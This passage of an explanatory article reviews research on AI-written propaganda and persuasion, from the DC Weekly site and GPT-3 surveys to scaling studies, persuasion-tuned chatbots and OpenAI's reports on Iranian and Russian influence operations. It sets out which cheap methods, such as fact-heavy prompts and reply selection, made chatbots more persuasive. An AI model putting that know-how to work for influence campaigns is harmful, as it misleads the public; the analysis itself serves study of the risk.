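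The researchers also concluded that the site covered a wider range of topics after the switch. They used a statistical model to estimate what share of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, then calculated the article's entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is a topic's share. Entropy is zero when an article covers only one topic and rises as it mixes more of them. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45.

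This is weaker evidence than it looks, because it measures the mix of subjects within a typical article, not the variety across the whole site. A newspaper whose 28 reporters each covered a single subject would score zero. The change in sources is better evidence that the site became broader. A separate analysis found that coverage shifted toward guns, crime and international news and away from American domestic affairs. The increase in coverage of guns and crime remained after the researchers allowed for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

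To see whether the site had become less persuasive as it published more, Wack and colleagues ran a survey modelled on the one by Goldstein and colleagues. They randomly drew ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and showed them to American adults, 880 of whom they included in the analysis. Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement with their theses. The earlier ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Respondents also found the website about equally credible whichever period their article came from.

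The two sets of articles may still have differed in quality by too little for the survey to detect. Their credibility ratings differed by 1.2 points on a 100-point scale, and the published P-value of 0.513 implies a margin of error of roughly 3.6 points either way. That rules out a large loss of credibility but not a small one. If the persuasion scores were about as precise, the survey could easily have missed a gap like the 3.9 points that Goldstein and colleagues found with nine times as many people. Ten articles per period is also a small sample of what the site published, and a different ten might have given different results.

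DC Weekly's earlier articles were almost all copied from other outlets, and its later ones were AI rewrites of articles that other people had reported. Wack and colleagues therefore tested whether an AI rewrite persuades about as well as a copied original, which is not quite a comparison between people and machines. Whether it does was the practical question for the site's operators, because a rewrite is much harder to trace to its source.

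## Are newer models more persuasive, and does it matter outside surveys?

Goldstein and colleagues expected later models to write propaganda at least as persuasive as GPT-3's. Researchers have since tested dozens of newer models, but mostly on other tasks. The largest persuasion experiments of 2025 and 2026 used ordinary political arguments, such as the case against a higher minimum wage. They test the prediction only indirectly, because most people have firmer opinions on such questions than on the claims in the GPT-3 study. One large 2025 study did use election disinformation, but it tested whether readers could tell who had written it.

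### Can readers recognise newer models' text?

*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models, from GPT-2 to Meta's Llama 3, released in April 2024. Each model wrote material for an imaginary British disinformation campaign: the first two sentences of a news story, profiles of fake Twitter users, tweets about the story and replies to them. In two experiments, the story accused a member of parliament of misusing campaign funds. In a third, it gave a false date for local elections.

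The researchers recruited 2,340 people in the UK. For each kind of text, a participant saw 15 items by one model and 15 by people, and labelled each as human or AI. Participants labelled text from nine of the 13 models as human more than half the time. The figure was 62% for Llama 3 and 59% for Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, both higher on average than for text written by people. The two oldest models, GPT-2 and T5, did worst. Size mattered less than age, since Microsoft's Phi-2, with two billion parameters, did about as well as GPT-4.

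This test was demanding in one way, because participants saw 15 items from the same model and could learn its habits. It was easy in other ways, because the texts were very short and the human versions came from another research team, not professional propagandists. The models did worse with the false election date, which required local detail.

Of the models tested, only Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro explicitly refused more than 10% of requests in any category. Text that passes as human-written helps a campaign avoid exposure, but Williams and colleagues did not measure whether anyone believed the stories.

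### Does a bigger model persuade better?

GPT-2's credibility scores rose less with the second increase in size than with the first. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and other researchers looked for the same pattern in persuasion by showing each reader a single message from one of 24 models. The larger models were only marginally more persuasive, an advantage that Williams and colleagues attribute to staying coherent and on topic. Bocconi University, summarizing the research, suggested that single political messages may be nearly as persuasive as they can be.

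A ceiling of this kind makes sense. A very small model may write incoherently or miss the point it is supposed to argue, so a somewhat larger one does better. Once a model reliably writes a clear message on the right subject, making it larger does little to improve the message.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how a model's size affects its persuasiveness in conversation. Its three experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten messages with a chatbot that argued for one side, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation. A 10-point effect here means that the average rating moved 10 points along the scale, not that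 10 people in 100 changed sides, so the results are not comparable with GPT-3's 19.1-point effect on thesis agreement.

The researchers fitted this relationship between persuasion and the amount of computing used to train a model:

effect = constant + 1.59 × log₁₀(training computing)

Each tenfold increase in computing therefore adds about 1.6 points. Returns diminish because going from 10 units to 100 adds the same number of points as going from 1 to 10 but takes ten times as much additional computing. At this rate, a developer who wanted five more points from scale alone would need about 1,400 times the computing.

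The effect of size may be even smaller for commercial models. Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable link between size and persuasion among models that companies had trained in their own ways. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points and the August 2024 version by 8.6, though the two were probably the same size. Grok 3, which was probably much larger, moved it by 9.1.

### Training and prompting for persuasion

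Other changes did as much as a tenfold increase in computing, or more, and cost far less.

| Change | Gain on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training computing | 1.6 |
| Choosing the most promising reply, open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing the most promising reply, companies' own models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Tailoring arguments to the person | 0.4 |
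| Conversation instead of one written message | 2.9 to 3.6 |

The researchers trained a separate program on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and the program picked the most promising one. This method is a form of post-training, the adjustments developers make after a model's main training. By contrast, training chatbots to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from the first experiment had no detectable effect.

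Hackenburg and colleagues reported that post-training raised persuasiveness by up to 51% and prompting by up to 27%. Both are percentages of a small effect, so they amount to only a few points. The 27% gain came from replacing a basic prompt to be as persuasive as possible, which produced an average effect of 8.3 points, with one asking for facts and evidence, which produced 10.6. The 51% probably refers to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model whose effect rose from about 6 points to about 9 after post-training. That was enough to match the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a propagandist would not need the newest or most expensive model.

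The same methods made the chatbots less accurate, though that wouldn't deter a propagandist, who doesn't mind errors. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. A chatbot that has to produce 25 facts in a few minutes may run out of reliable ones, so the loss of accuracy doesn't show that false claims persuade better than true ones.

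### Do newer models beat human persuaders?

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) argued that earlier research had tested only older models. The comparison of 24 models, for example, included nothing newer than Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo. Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven models from 2025 with 19,145 people and concluded that chatbots are now more persuasive than real campaign advertisements.

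The evidence for this comes from the first of their two experiments, in August 2025. On whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower university fees that states charge their own residents, a conversation with a chatbot raised support by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video of 30 to 60 seconds. Both figures are relative to people who watched an unrelated video, and the difference between them is far too large to be due to chance.

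On the minimum wage, the chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, but a technical fault meant that participants assigned to see the advertisement saw a blank page instead. The researchers substituted a result from their own earlier study, in which an advertisement had an effect of 9.7 points, and adjusted it to 5.9 to allow for differences between the two groups of participants. The chatbots' lead was 7.7 points with that adjustment and 3.9 without it.

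The second experiment, in November 2025, included no advertisement because the researchers considered the question settled. They compared only four of the seven models with advertisements: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. For the other three, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5, the claim rests on the assumption that newer models persuade at least as well as older ones.

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, reached a less dramatic conclusion. They combined 12 results from seven studies that compared a model directly with people, with 17,422 participants in total. Because the studies used different scales, the researchers converted every result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between the AI and human averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), with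 a small correction for sample size.

The combined result was a *g* of 0.02 in favour of AI, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If answers on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 30, AI would lead by 0.6 points, with an interval from 1.4 points behind to 2.8 ahead. This is insufficient evidence of any overall difference, and it makes a large average advantage for either side unlikely.

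Both findings can be right, partly because the studies compared AI with different kinds of human persuasion. Some of the people in the meta-analysis were live persuaders, who could answer objections as a chatbot can and a video can't. In the British experiments, a conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message by a model of the same name. The chatbots' lead over the immigration video was similar, at 50%. The two studies used different measures and took place in different countries, so the similarity may be a coincidence, but the chatbots may have beaten the video mostly because they could converse.

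Seven of the 12 results in the meta-analysis came from single messages, which gave the models no such advantage. The models were also older, with five results coming from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and none from a model newer than Claude 3.7. Nearly half of the participants came from an earlier study by Chen's group, which found an older Claude model about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. Because the setting was so similar, that finding is the best sign that newer models are more persuasive.

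Hölbling and colleagues tried to separate these influences statistically. Their analysis suggested that conversations gave AI a large advantage, but also that GPT-3 did better against people than GPT-4 did. They acknowledged that twelve results are too few to estimate so many effects at once.

Of the seven studies, only the one by Goldstein and colleagues concerned propaganda. Their prediction is probably still right for articles, because nothing in the newer research suggests models have become worse at writing them. But GPT-3 had already achieved 83% of the original propaganda's effect, and single messages seem to gain little from better models. A campaign that could draw people into conversation would have more to gain.

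### How many people would an article persuade?

Outside a survey, a campaign has to find its own audience, and its total influence depends on four things:

people persuaded = people shown the message × share who read it × persuasion effect × share of the effect that lasts

The example below uses GPT-3's persuasion effect from the survey by Goldstein and colleagues. The other three inputs are invented.

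| Step | Figure | Source | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown the article | 1,000,000 | Invented | 1,000,000 |
| Read it | 2% | Invented | 20,000 |
| Agree because of it | 19.1 points | Survey | 3,820 |
| Still agree later | A tenth | Invented | About 380 |

In this example, better writing matters less than a larger audience. If a newer model matched the original propaganda's 23-point effect, the article would at first persuade 4,600 people, 780 more than it does now. If the writing stayed the same but 4% of people read it instead of 2%, it would at first persuade 7,640.

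The survey figure is probably too high for this purpose, but the invented figure for how much of the effect lasts may be too low. In the British experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. At that rate, 1,400 to 1,600 people would still agree. But the conversations in those experiments lasted nine minutes on average, and the effect of an article that someone skims on a phone may fade faster.

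Cost estimates also suggest that writing is no longer the main obstacle. Williams and colleagues calculated that ten human-written articles a day would cost about $4,500 a month from a Chinese content service, while Gemini could write them for about 30 cents.

The saving is much smaller once a campaign has to pay to reach people. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that chatbots would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The calculations concern different kinds of campaign, but they fit Simon's argument that getting people's attention is now harder than being persuasive. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) similarly forecasts that most people will go on consuming little political news and that lasting changes in opinion will remain hard to achieve on a large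 scale.

### What is known about real audiences?

Propagandists use newer models. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) describes Iranian state propagandists using Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and a former editor of a Russian state outlet using it to produce articles. AI can increase the quantity and quality of such work, but it is still unclear whether the campaigns influence public opinion.

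Some of the best recent evidence on audiences comes from two operations that OpenAI described in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* in October 2026, after banning the accounts behind them. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Iranian operators used ChatGPT to generate batches of social media comments, which drew relatively few likes, views or replies. But they also invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitches, and placed nearly 100 pieces in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers.

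Followers are potential viewers, so even that figure belongs in the first row of the table above. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reported that one of the fake journalists posted in a section of the American site Daily Kos where anyone can publish without review. But the Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, published at least 21 articles by four of the fake journalists. Darren Linvill, who had investigated DC Weekly, told NPR that an Iranian operation would have struggled to write so authentically a few years earlier. Better text seems to have helped these propagandists most by getting them past editors to an existing audience.

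The Russian operation, which targeted Latin America, went further with less help from AI. Its operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and AI-made fakes were a minority of the work. In those reports, they claimed to have posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Peruvian outlet reported that one of these events took place. Polish media picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

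OpenAI considered this the widest-reaching influence operation it had found. But the operators had reason to exaggerate, and OpenAI found they had taken credit for other events they did not cause. The decisive step was also an impersonation that people could have carried out without a language model.

Some of the operation's other false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials, but those responses don't show how many people believed the claims. OpenAI also sees only the campaigns that use its products and get caught. More careful operators, or those who run a model on their own computers, may have reached larger or smaller audiences.

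A campaign may work without changing beliefs. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) write in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* that Russian operations now mostly try to change what people talk about. Linvill and his colleagues at Clemson University tested this by following invented stories about Ukraine's president from social media into Google searches. The persuasion experiments would miss this effect, because the researchers chose the subject and then asked people what they thought of it.

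AI search tools can also repeat propaganda in a more credible form. In October 2026 a fake video, linked to Russia and probably made with AI, accused the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A person who asks a chatbot about a rumour is already paying attention to it, whereas the Iranian comments failed to attract attention.
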